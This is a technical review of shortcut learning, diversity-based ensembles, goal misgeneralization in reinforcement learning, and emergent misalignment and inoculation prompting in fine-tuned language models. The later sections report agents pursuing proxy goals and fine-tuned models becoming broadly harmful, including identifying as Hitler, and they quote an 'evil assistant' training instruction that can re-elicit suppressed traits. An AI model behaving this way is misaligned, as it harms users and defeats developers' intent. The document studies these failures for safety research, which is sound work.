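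A second theorem concerns a slightly later point, when the network has approximately reached the best linear fit. It defines the noise ratio R of a feature as the standard deviation of its noise divided by its size. If the minority is small enough, the core feature's contribution to the output is at most about

√2 · R_s/R_c

With labels of +1 and −1, that contribution is at most 0.14 if the shortcut's noise ratio is a tenth of the core feature's. If the two ratios are equal, the limit rises to 1.41, which is too high to be informative. So the theorem is useful only when the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature. It also covers only the early, nearly linear phase of training, so it can't by itself explain why a fully trained network still ignores the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR.

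Yang and colleagues turned this into a method called SPARE. They train a network for a few passes through the data, cluster its outputs within each class, and then sample examples from smaller clusters more often. The largest reported gain in worst-group accuracy over earlier methods is 21.1% in the abstract but 42.9% in the introduction. SPARE can work without group labels, even for choosing its settings. Yang and colleagues also report that it identified a shortcut in a subset of ImageNet where none was previously known, and improved accuracy on the minority groups.

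### Keeping a tenth of the training data

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) remove most of the data instead of resampling it. They first train a network that is meant to learn only the shortcut. After each pass, they give more weight to the examples the network already fits best, which strengthens its initial preference.

They then freeze this network and train a second one, adding the logarithm of the first network's probabilities to the second network's logits. If the first network gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the second starts with a training signal of 0.05 from that example. If the first gives it 5%, the signal is 0.95, or 19 times as large. The second network therefore learns mostly from examples the first gets wrong.

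Each example gets one score from each of the two networks, its average loss over that network's training. Average loss is a substitute for a memorization score, which measures how much a network's prediction on an example depends on having trained on it, but takes far more computation. Fazla and Hashemi use the first score to separate likely exceptions from the rest. They keep the exceptions, up to the chosen limit, and fill any remaining places with other examples. When they keep only a small part of the data, they choose these other examples from across the range of the second score, so that the subset includes both easy and difficult core features.

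The table compares training on all the data with training on the selected 10%. Both use ordinary training with balanced classes. Average accuracy is in brackets. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are two more image datasets with known shortcuts.

| Dataset | All data | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% (98.0%) | 91.9% (92.8%) |
| Coloured MNIST | 56.6% (76.0%) | 83.4% (91.8%) |
| MetaShift | 73.2% (87.3%) | 79.4% (85.0%) |
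| UrbanCars-B | 66.0% (83.3%) | 84.3% (86.9%) |

A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 images, and the training set has 240 exceptions. If the selected tenth includes all of them, they make up half of it and the background no longer predicts the label. This balance seems to account for the gain on Waterbirds, since a random subset with equal groups reached 92.7%, while a random tenth of the data reached only 62.2%. Keeping the examples with the largest errors early in training gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but only 35.2% on MetaShift, so selecting by a single measure of difficulty was unreliable.

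Fazla and Hashemi assume that the network learns the shortcut first. Their own theorem, which uses the neural tangent kernel approximation, requires that

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of majority examples. The formulas of Yang and colleagues give the same condition for the shortcut to dominate early outputs, if strength means squared size. With a 95% shortcut, both require the shortcut to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

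If the core feature is the stronger one, an example may have a high early loss because it is an unusual member of its class or has the wrong label, not because of a shortcut. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the early outputs separate those examples cleanly. SPARE would then draw about as many wrongly labelled examples as correctly labelled ones from a class. Fazla and Hashemi's procedure, set to keep a tenth of the data, could select only wrongly labelled examples.

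## Training several models to disagree

Methods such as SPARE look for training examples that contradict the shortcut. If there are none, as in MNIST-CIFAR, nothing in the training data shows whether the digit or the photograph is the core feature. One can instead train several models that fit the data using different features, then choose among them with information from outside the training set.

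An ordinary ensemble doesn't offer this choice, because networks with different random starts still prefer the same easy feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* with collages of four small images: an MNIST digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a car or truck. In the training data, each of the four predicts the label perfectly. They trained 32 fully connected networks from different random seeds and tested them on collages in which only one of the four images still matched the label. Every network used only the MNIST digit and did no better than chance when one of the other three matched the label instead.

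### Penalizing similar input gradients

Teney and colleagues therefore train the networks together, with a penalty that pushes them apart. The penalty uses the input gradient ∇g, which describes how a network's score for its predicted class changes as each input number changes. The combined loss is

Σ_i R(g_i) + λ · Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇g_i(h_k) · ∇g_j(h_k)

where R is the ordinary training loss and h_k is training example k, given either as pixels or as features from a fixed network. The dot product is large when the same inputs push two networks' scores in the same direction. Near a training example, a network's score is approximately

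g_i(h) ≈ g_i(h_k) + (h − h_k) · ∇g_i(h_k)

Training makes the first term similar in all the networks, so they can differ on new inputs only through their gradients. The method needs no data beyond the training set.

The table gives the accuracy in percent of the best network for each part of the collage.

| Networks | Digit | House number | Clothing | Car or truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with different random seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
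| 32 with spectral decoupling | 99.1 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| 8 with the gradient penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 96 with the gradient penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that part predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Spectral decoupling did not help, as the two-weight model of gradient starvation would suggest.

The gradient penalty has trouble with larger inputs. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) repeated the experiment with collages of 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16, and a set of 16 networks found only the digit. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) suggest that this happens because two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still use the same information. Teney and colleagues had seen this when they trained the networks one after another, since each new network could use another pixel of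 the digit. Yunis suspected a similar problem in networks trained with earlier directions removed.

Results on more natural images are modest. On BAR, a set of photographs of human activities, the penalty improved the best of 64 networks from 64.9% to 67.1%, but spectral decoupling reached 67.0%, and the researchers tuned both penalties on the test set. A test across datasets is more convincing. They chose the network that did best on paintings in PACS, a collection of images in four visual styles, and tested it on photographs from another collection. Its AUC for recognizing horses and people was 0.80, compared with 0.75 for the best network trained without the penalty.

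### Disagreement on unlabelled images

The other two methods measure disagreement on unlabelled images, which should include combinations of features that are missing from the training set.

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. It trains one network with several output heads, each of which makes its own prediction ŷ. The loss is

Σ_i L(f_i) + λ₁ · Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷ_i; ŷ_j) + λ₂ · Σ_i KL(p(ŷ_i) ‖ p(y))

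L is the cross-entropy loss of each head on the labelled data. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is zero when the predictions are statistically independent. The KL term measures how far a head's mix of predicted labels is from an expected mix p(y), and keeps the head from giving every unlabelled image the same label. Someone then labels a few images, usually 16, on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

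Pagliardini and colleagues call theirs D-BAT. It trains separate networks in sequence, starting with an ordinary one. Each later network minimizes the training loss plus α times a penalty on every unlabelled image. For two networks and two classes, the penalty is

−log[p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to each label. If both are 90% confident, the penalty is 1.71 when they agree and 0.20 when they disagree.

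### Four images in which shape and colour conflict

Suppose every training image shows either a red circle with label 1 or a blue square with label 0, and ordinary training produces a model that follows colour. The unlabelled set contains four images in which shape and colour conflict. A new model could fit the training data by also following colour, by following shape, or by following shape in large images and colour in small ones.

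| Unlabelled image | Colour rule | Shape rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large blue circle | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Small blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Large red square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small red square | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disagreements with the colour model | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Mutual information with the colour model | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

D-BAT favours the shape rule, which disagrees with the colour model on all four images. DivDis favours the mixed rule. It penalizes the shape rule as heavily as a copy of the colour rule, because the shape model's answer is always the opposite of the colour model's and so can be predicted from it. The gradient penalty is computed on the training images, not on these four. It favours the shape rule over a copy of the colour rule because the gradient of a score that depends only on shape is perpendicular to the gradient of one that depends only on colour.

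The preferences change if the unlabelled set contains one image of each combination: a red circle, a blue circle, a red square and a blue square. Shape and colour are now independent, so DivDis accepts the shape rule. D-BAT also rewards disagreement about the red circle and the blue square, where the colour model is right. If α is large, the new model may reverse the colour rule and get the training images wrong.

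Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity, based on the case where the unlabelled set contains only conflicting images. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information because a model that always gives the opposite answer to the first model still relies on the same feature, so disagreement alone doesn't show that a model has found a new one. Each argument holds for a different kind of unlabelled set.

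Benoit, Jiang and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers on points in a square, using a version of DivDis that trains its models in sequence, in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). If the shortcut is wrong for every unlabelled point, D-BAT finds the core feature, while DivDis finds a diagonal boundary that misclassifies half of the conflicting points. By their formula, the share DivDis misclassifies falls to a third when the shortcut is right for 25% of the unlabelled points, and to zero when it is right for 50%. At 50%, D-BAT learns the reverse of the shortcut.

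On MNIST-CIFAR, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabelled images moved away from a method's best mix. The effect was much smaller on CelebA with hair colour as the label and no exceptions in training:

| Unlabelled images in which gender matches hair colour | D-BAT | DivDis, trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 100% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

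Each method did best at the mix the theory predicts, but DivDis did as well as D-BAT even at 0%. Both did worst when none of the unlabelled images contradicted the shortcut. So both methods still need such images, though the images don't need labels.

### Results when the shortcut is always right in training

Lee and colleagues removed all minority examples from several training sets. They used the original validation images, which still contained minority examples, as unlabelled data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

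| Task (shortcut) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA: open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA: attractive (smiling) | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA: wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA: heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI (negation words) | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Group DRO had no minority examples here, and only DivDis saw the unlabelled exceptions, so large gains are unsurprising. Two other comparisons are more informative about the method. On Waterbirds, training two ordinary networks and using labels to choose the better one gave only 36.0%, so the gain comes from making the heads differ. DivDis with 4 labelled images from the new conditions also beat last-layer retraining with 128.

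Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on images in which colour or an MNIST digit predicted the label perfectly in training but was random at test time. They used two kinds of unlabelled data: images like the test images, and images of classes absent from both training and testing, such as frogs and cats in place of cars and trucks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT, test-like images | D-BAT, other classes |
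|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and photograph | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |

The last column for coloured digits comes from an easier five-digit version, on which ordinary training reached 27.1%. D-BAT can work without images from the test conditions, but it lost most of its gain on the hardest feature.

When the training data do contain exceptions, disagreement has less of an advantage. When the researchers tuned both methods with group labels, DivDis reached 85.6% worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds and Just Train Twice reached 86.7%. On CelebA, DivDis reached 55.0% and Just Train Twice reached 81.1%. DivDis was ahead on both datasets when the researchers tuned for average accuracy instead.

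DivDis produced a smaller gain on a naturally occurring shortcut. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the drain used to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. DivDis raised AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737.

### Disagreement that finds nothing useful

A network can also satisfy the D-BAT penalty without learning another core feature. If the unlabelled images look different from the training images, the network can use colour to classify the training images and reverse its answer everywhere else. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a new feature. Larger networks find such solutions more easily, and Pagliardini and colleagues needed α values from 1 for small networks down to 0.000001 for a ResNet-50.

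Benoit and colleagues show that models can disagree with one another without any of them doing better than guessing. For suitable values of n, they construct 2n − 1 ways to label n unlabelled images. Any two agree on at most half of the images, and each matches the correct labels on at most half. For the four images above, this gives seven different models. A large enough network could represent any of them and still fit the training data.

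In practice, two or three models can be enough because training still favours simple functions. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as a search among the few simplest solutions instead of only the simplest. These methods therefore depend on simplicity bias, and they should work best when the core feature is the next easiest to learn after the shortcut.

What the next model learns depends on the architecture and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues tried both methods with several pretrained networks on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in different visual styles, and on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions to the link between bird and background. The best network beat the second best by 10 to 20 percentage points, but no network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would do best. Training up to five models instead of two did not close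 the gap, and D-BAT with the second-best network on Waterbirds stayed at 57.1%.

Another experiment shows that the right architecture depends on the unlabelled images. Benoit and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and chose training images whose true label agreed with two shortcuts, one that fully connected networks tend to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. They then trained D-BAT with two different sets of unlabelled images.

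| Shortcut that is always wrong in the unlabelled set | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| The ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The other shortcut was right half the time in each set. D-BAT worked only if the unlabelled images consistently contradicted whatever the initial network had learned. A developer who doesn't know what the network learned can't easily choose such images.

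### Choosing among the models

All the models fit the training data, so a developer can't use validation images from the same source to choose between them. Teney and colleagues argue that any method needs outside information to generalize to new conditions, and that their approach only postpones this need until after training. The information could be a few labelled examples from the new conditions, or an expert's judgement of which part of the image each model uses. Most of their results assume a perfect choice of model, as do those of Benoit and colleagues, so they show how well the best available model performs rather than the one a developer would pick in practice.

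The choice can be cheap when the models differ greatly. On MNIST-CIFAR, DivDis needed one label if the researchers picked an image on which the heads disagreed. For randomly chosen images, Lee and colleagues prove that a sufficient number of labels is

m = 2 · log(2N/δ) / Δ²

where N is the number of heads, δ the accepted chance of a wrong choice, and Δ the difference in error rate between the best two heads. For two heads and a δ of 5%, this gives 36 labels if the error rates differ by 50 percentage points and 877 if they differ by 10. The labels must still come from conditions in which the shortcut fails, so someone has to know roughly what those conditions will be.

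Averaging the models avoids having to choose one, but the average still includes models that rely on the wrong features. On BAR, the gradient penalty raised the accuracy of the average of 64 networks from 63.1% to 66.1%, but on PACS the gain was only half a percentage point. Teney and colleagues warn that the BAR improvement is not a general benefit. In the example with shapes, averaging a colour model and a shape model that are equally confident gives a tie on all four images.

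A tie between models can still be a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on photographs of unfamiliar classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave a class more than 90% probability, while D-BAT ensembles mostly stayed below 70%. The D-BAT ensembles were slightly less accurate on the familiar classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

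### Several hypotheses at test time

Recent work applies the idea after training. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use, usually by making its predictions more confident. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports five runs of one such method on blurred ImageNet photographs, with only the random seed changed. The resulting networks were almost equally confident, with average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing the most confident network would not have selected the most accurate one.

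Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network's normalization layers, keep all other layers fixed and shared, and average the predictions. They add penalties to keep the copies different and report that a penalty based on input gradients works best. The printed formula has a minus sign that would reward similar gradients, but the text describes the opposite. On corrupted photographs, accuracy improved by 3–4% when the types of corruption were mixed, and by 2–3% when the network received one image at a time. Much of the second gain may come from averaging, since keeping several copies already improved a vision transformer by 2.2%.

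This removes the need to choose a model and to collect unlabelled data in advance, but the underlying limits remain. If only one copy relies on the core feature, the others can outvote it. Adaptation also changes only the normalization layers, so it can reweight features the network already extracts but is unlikely to add one that the network didn't learn in its original training.

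## Which goal an agent or language model learns from ambiguous training

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward for its actions instead of a label for each input. If two goals earn the same reward in every training environment, the reward doesn't favor either one, just as the labels in MNIST-CIFAR don't favor the digit or the photograph. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of examples is similarly ambiguous, because a narrow habit and a general one can fit the examples equally well.

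### Coins at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin gives a reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that went right earned as much reward as one that looked for the coin.

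When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. To find out which goal it had learned, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

The training algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and peaked just before the agent passed through the wall. In a test on 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimates. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to move right.

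The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The agent may not have learned to recognize coins. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making mistakes, and further investigation suggested that this state did not represent the coin. If so, CoinRun is more like MNIST-CIFAR without exceptions than like Waterbirds, where pretrained networks had useful features of the bird but gave them too little weight.

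Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it uses simpler features or provides more frequent feedback. Moving right seems simpler than finding a coin, but nobody in these studies measured whether it was the more available goal. Langosco and colleagues did not compare how fast an agent learns each goal separately.

The Keys and Chests game illustrates how the frequency of feedback can affect which goal an agent learns. The agent needs a key to open each chest and gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always worthwhile. When keys outnumbered chests after training, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Frequency of feedback has no close counterpart in image classification, where every example comes with a label.

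### Exceptions and the training signal from reward

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained on levels with the coin somewhere in the rightmost 20% learned to find coins anywhere. In a maze game, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the goal's position over a much larger region before the agent stopped heading for the upper right corner.

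In Waterbirds, networks still relied on the background even though it didn't match the bird in 5% of the training photographs. One possible reason for the difference from CoinRun is that a network can memorize those 240 mismatched photographs, whereas CoinRun generates a great variety of levels.

Theory about classifiers may not apply to agents, because reward produces a different training signal. Suppose an agent goes to the coin with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where v is a score computed by its network, and gets a reward of 1 if it does. Its expected reward is p, and the rate at which this rises with v is

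p · (1 − p)

For a classifier that gives the correct label a probability of p, the corresponding signal under cross-entropy is 1 − p. If p is 0.01, the classifier's signal is 0.99 and the agent's is 0.0099. A classifier therefore learns most from exceptions it gets badly wrong, while an agent learns almost nothing from them because it rarely gets the reward. In CoinRun, even an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it, which may be part of why exceptions in 2% of levels worked so well.

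An agent's behaviour also determines which situations it sees next, so its training data change as it learns. But the theorems on starvation and margins assume a fixed dataset.

### Agents that could follow colour or shape

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

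Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the agent often couldn't see the line because the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. The shrinking erased lines in about half of the levels, but gems in only about a fifth. They therefore built a simpler maze with pure colours and clearly visible objects, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each group, the agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels.

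Most of the first 100 agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. This seems to be because of how the network receives colour. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to detect a yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. The table shows which objects would be visible in each channel on a black background.

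| Choice | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Both | Gem only |
| Green line or yellow gem | Gem only | Both |
| Red line or green line | Red line only | Green line only |

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds. These split about evenly between the red and the green line, though many had no strong preference. Their choice between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in their choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour or shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

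Availability can't explain that choice, because a yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels. But it may explain why results for red and green lines differed more on textured backgrounds, whose brightness varies between channels.

The channel account also doesn't explain some behaviour. Agents trained to reach a red line on black could use only the red channel, in which a yellow line and a red gem are equally bright. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to choose the line, but the agents split about evenly. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one agent can therefore miss behaviour that another training run would produce.

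### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually guided agents more than colour. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, one agent for every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of these agents to reach a second object, which gave 96 more agents. They tested each of the 108 agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair.

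The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted a score to each object and used the difference between two objects' scores to predict which one the agent would choose. The predictions were right for 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

The preference for shape over colour may partly reflect larger images. Each square of Brown and Young's mazes was about 16 pixels wide, compared with two or three pixels in the largest mazes of the original game. But squares in the simplified maze of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were about 13 pixels wide, so image size can't explain all of the difference. Brown and Young call shape more "salient", but they infer this from the agents' choices, so it isn't independent evidence that agents follow the more available feature.

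Their two-stage experiments provide a closer parallel to gradient starvation. An agent that first learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring comes to value rings much less than it would if the ring had been a different color. Reversing the order of two such goals can greatly change the agent's final preferences.

In the simplified model above, an agent that already reaches red objects with a probability of 0.98 has a training signal of about 0.02, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, so it has little signal left for learning about rings. Brown and Young describe their results as consistent with gradient starvation, but they measured choices rather than gradients. They note that the results also fit loss of plasticity, a known effect in which networks become less able to learn after earlier training.

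They also built a model of this process in which a few numbers represent what an agent values and change to increase its reward. They report that the model predicts preferences well, even for kinds of training it was not fitted to. This is evidence that training history shapes goals predictably, at least in small mazes.

### General misalignment from narrow data

Fine-tuning a language model on insecure code or risky financial advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model could have fit the financial data by giving bad advice only about money, so the question is why it learns something more general.

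*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, shows that a small change can make a model generally misaligned. They used rank-1 adapters in just nine layers of a model with 14 billion parameters. Each adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. This suggests that the pretrained model already contained most of what it needed for general misalignment, but it doesn't show that a change producing only the narrow behaviour would have to be larger.

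Anna Soligo and colleagues directly compared the general and narrow solutions in 2026. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) summarize the result as showing that the general solution is much easier to reach, measured by efficiency and stability. Efficiency refers to the loss each solution reaches at equal norm, and stability to how well it withstands perturbation.

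The efficiency result resembles the minimum-norm argument, which says that training prefers a shortcut because it fits the data with smaller weights. If general misalignment gives a lower loss at the same norm, the model should need a smaller change to reach any given loss. But the minimum-norm argument depends on a theorem about linear classifiers trained indefinitely. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and stops early, and its relevant norm measures the change in the weights rather than the weights themselves. The measurements can show that the general solution requires a smaller change, but the theorem doesn't establish that this is why training finds it.

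In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a less misaligned solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with 29 learning-rate schedules. No schedule combined a similar or lower training loss with clearly better behaviour on other questions. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is hard to find, but changing the learning rate is a weak way to look for it because nothing in the training penalized general misalignment.

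Fine-tuning may also cause some emergent misalignment by overwriting a model's earlier safety training, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both datasets caused general misalignment, although the downvoted answers caused more. A model has little apparent reason to learn a harmful general goal from the upvoted answers, so this overwriting may explain part of the effect.

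The pretrained model also affects which questions get harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues used a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning to predict 20% to 50% of the variation in how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Earlier work found that pretraining changes which features are available to a classifier, and something similar may happen here. A theory that starts from random weights can't predict which general habits a pretrained model will learn easily.

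The measured rate of general misalignment also depends on the test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard benchmark changes the rate substantially.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can influence what a model learns from ambiguous data by adding to the training prompts an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. They leave the answers unchanged and remove the instruction when the model is in use. Two teams tested this method independently in 2025, and both called it inoculation prompting.

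Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals.

They then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The instruction greatly reduced general misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. With insecure code, an instruction that described the flawed code also worked, but a similarly worded one that did not mention flaws did not.

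In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a shortcut by training Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this relation. Telling the model during training that reviews mentioning ambiance score higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while naming a different topic helped much less. The method needs no group labels, but the developer has to know the shortcut.

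Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising and so reduces the "optimization pressure" to change the model in general. They support this with the probabilities that the model gives to different answers during training, not with measured gradients. Wichers and colleagues offer a formula for the trait itself:

change in the trait = k · (level in the training data − level the instruction produces before training)

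The change is measured without the instruction, and k is how well the effect of training carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose k is 1, the model does not show the trait at first, and the training answers show it at a level of 90 out of 100. Ordinary training then raises the trait by 90 points. If the instruction already produces a level of 70, training with the instruction raises the trait by only 20 points.

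The formula implies that instructions that produce more of the trait before training should protect better. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, the correlation between how much of the trait an instruction produced before training and how well it protected ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, the untrained model did not follow the instructions, so the comparison was uninformative. The method can also suppress a wanted trait. An instruction to be playful stopped a model from learning empathy, apparently because playful answers also tend to be empathetic.

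Neither team gives a derivation from gradients, but the cross-entropy loss suggests one. If an instruction raises the probability of the correct next token (a word or part of a word) from 0.01 to 0.90, the size of the gradient on that token's logit falls from 0.99 to 0.10. Adding the instruction would then be a deliberate way to produce the effect that a feature learned early has in gradient starvation.

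Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested this idea by measuring gradients. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers, with and without instructions to be evil. They defined the evil direction as the difference between the model's average internal activity on evil and on non-evil answers. They measured how closely the training signal lined up with this direction using the cosine, which is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for none.

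| Instructions in the training prompts | Loss on the answers | Alignment with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.703 | 0.0122 |
| Neutral | 3.831 | 0.0145 |
| Evil | 3.358 | 0.0023 |

The evil instructions lowered both the loss and the push towards the trait, as the gradient explanation predicts. When the instructions were removed after training, a judge model rated the answers 31.6 out of 100 for evil, compared with 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning.

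But the smaller push along this direction can't be why the method works. When Grant and colleagues removed that part of the gradient during ordinary training, the model still became evil, scoring 89.6 instead of 90.0. Removing it during inoculation also made almost no difference. Forcing the gradient to point away from the trait did prevent the model from learning it, so the direction matters, but inoculation must also work in some other way. Given the lower loss, the explanation could still involve the gradient along many directions.

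Another possibility is that the model still learns the trait but connects it with the instruction. *Shifting the Gradient* gives some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. If it were, an arbitrary cue should work as well as the instruction, but random and neutral sentences left at least 95% of the trait in place.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that the connection can still be strong. Its experiments used fine-tuning that can lead models to identify themselves as Hitler. After training with one inoculation prompt, the models never did so without a system prompt, but they did in 90% of answers when given the inoculation prompt. Another inoculation prompt reduced misaligned answers only from 11% to 6%, and some harmless-looking system prompts raised the rate again.

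*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared prompts that bring back a suppressed behaviour. The more strongly a prompt brought it back, the more closely the model's internal state resembled its state under the training instruction. This similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording did. The result is a correlation from two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Along with the Hitler experiment, it suggests that inoculation affects when a model shows a trait at least as much as whether the model learns the trait.

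### Easy and hard tokens in fine-tuning

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, apply the term "gradient starvation" to the tokens within an answer. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token equally, but common phrases and punctuation are far more frequent than the tokens that decide whether an argument is correct. Shen and colleagues claim that the average gradient is much larger for easy tokens than for hard ones:

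E[‖∇L‖ | easy token] ≫ E[‖∇L‖ | hard token]

They say that training effort therefore goes to easy tokens before the model can learn the features needed for reasoning. As a remedy, they propose weighting tokens differently or leaving some out of the loss. Their position paper supports the inequality with citations rather than measurements.

The inequality as written is doubtful once the model has learned the easy tokens. Suppose there are 50 easy tokens for each hard one, and the model gives the hard one a probability of 0.01. If the easy tokens each have a probability of 0.5, their signals add up to 25, compared with 0.99 for the hard token. Once their probability reaches 0.99, they add up to only 0.5. So easy tokens can dominate early in training because there are more of them, but cross-entropy shifts the signal towards the hard ones as the model learns the easy ones. The gradient on the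 weights also depends on how strongly each weight affects the logits, which this calculation leaves out.

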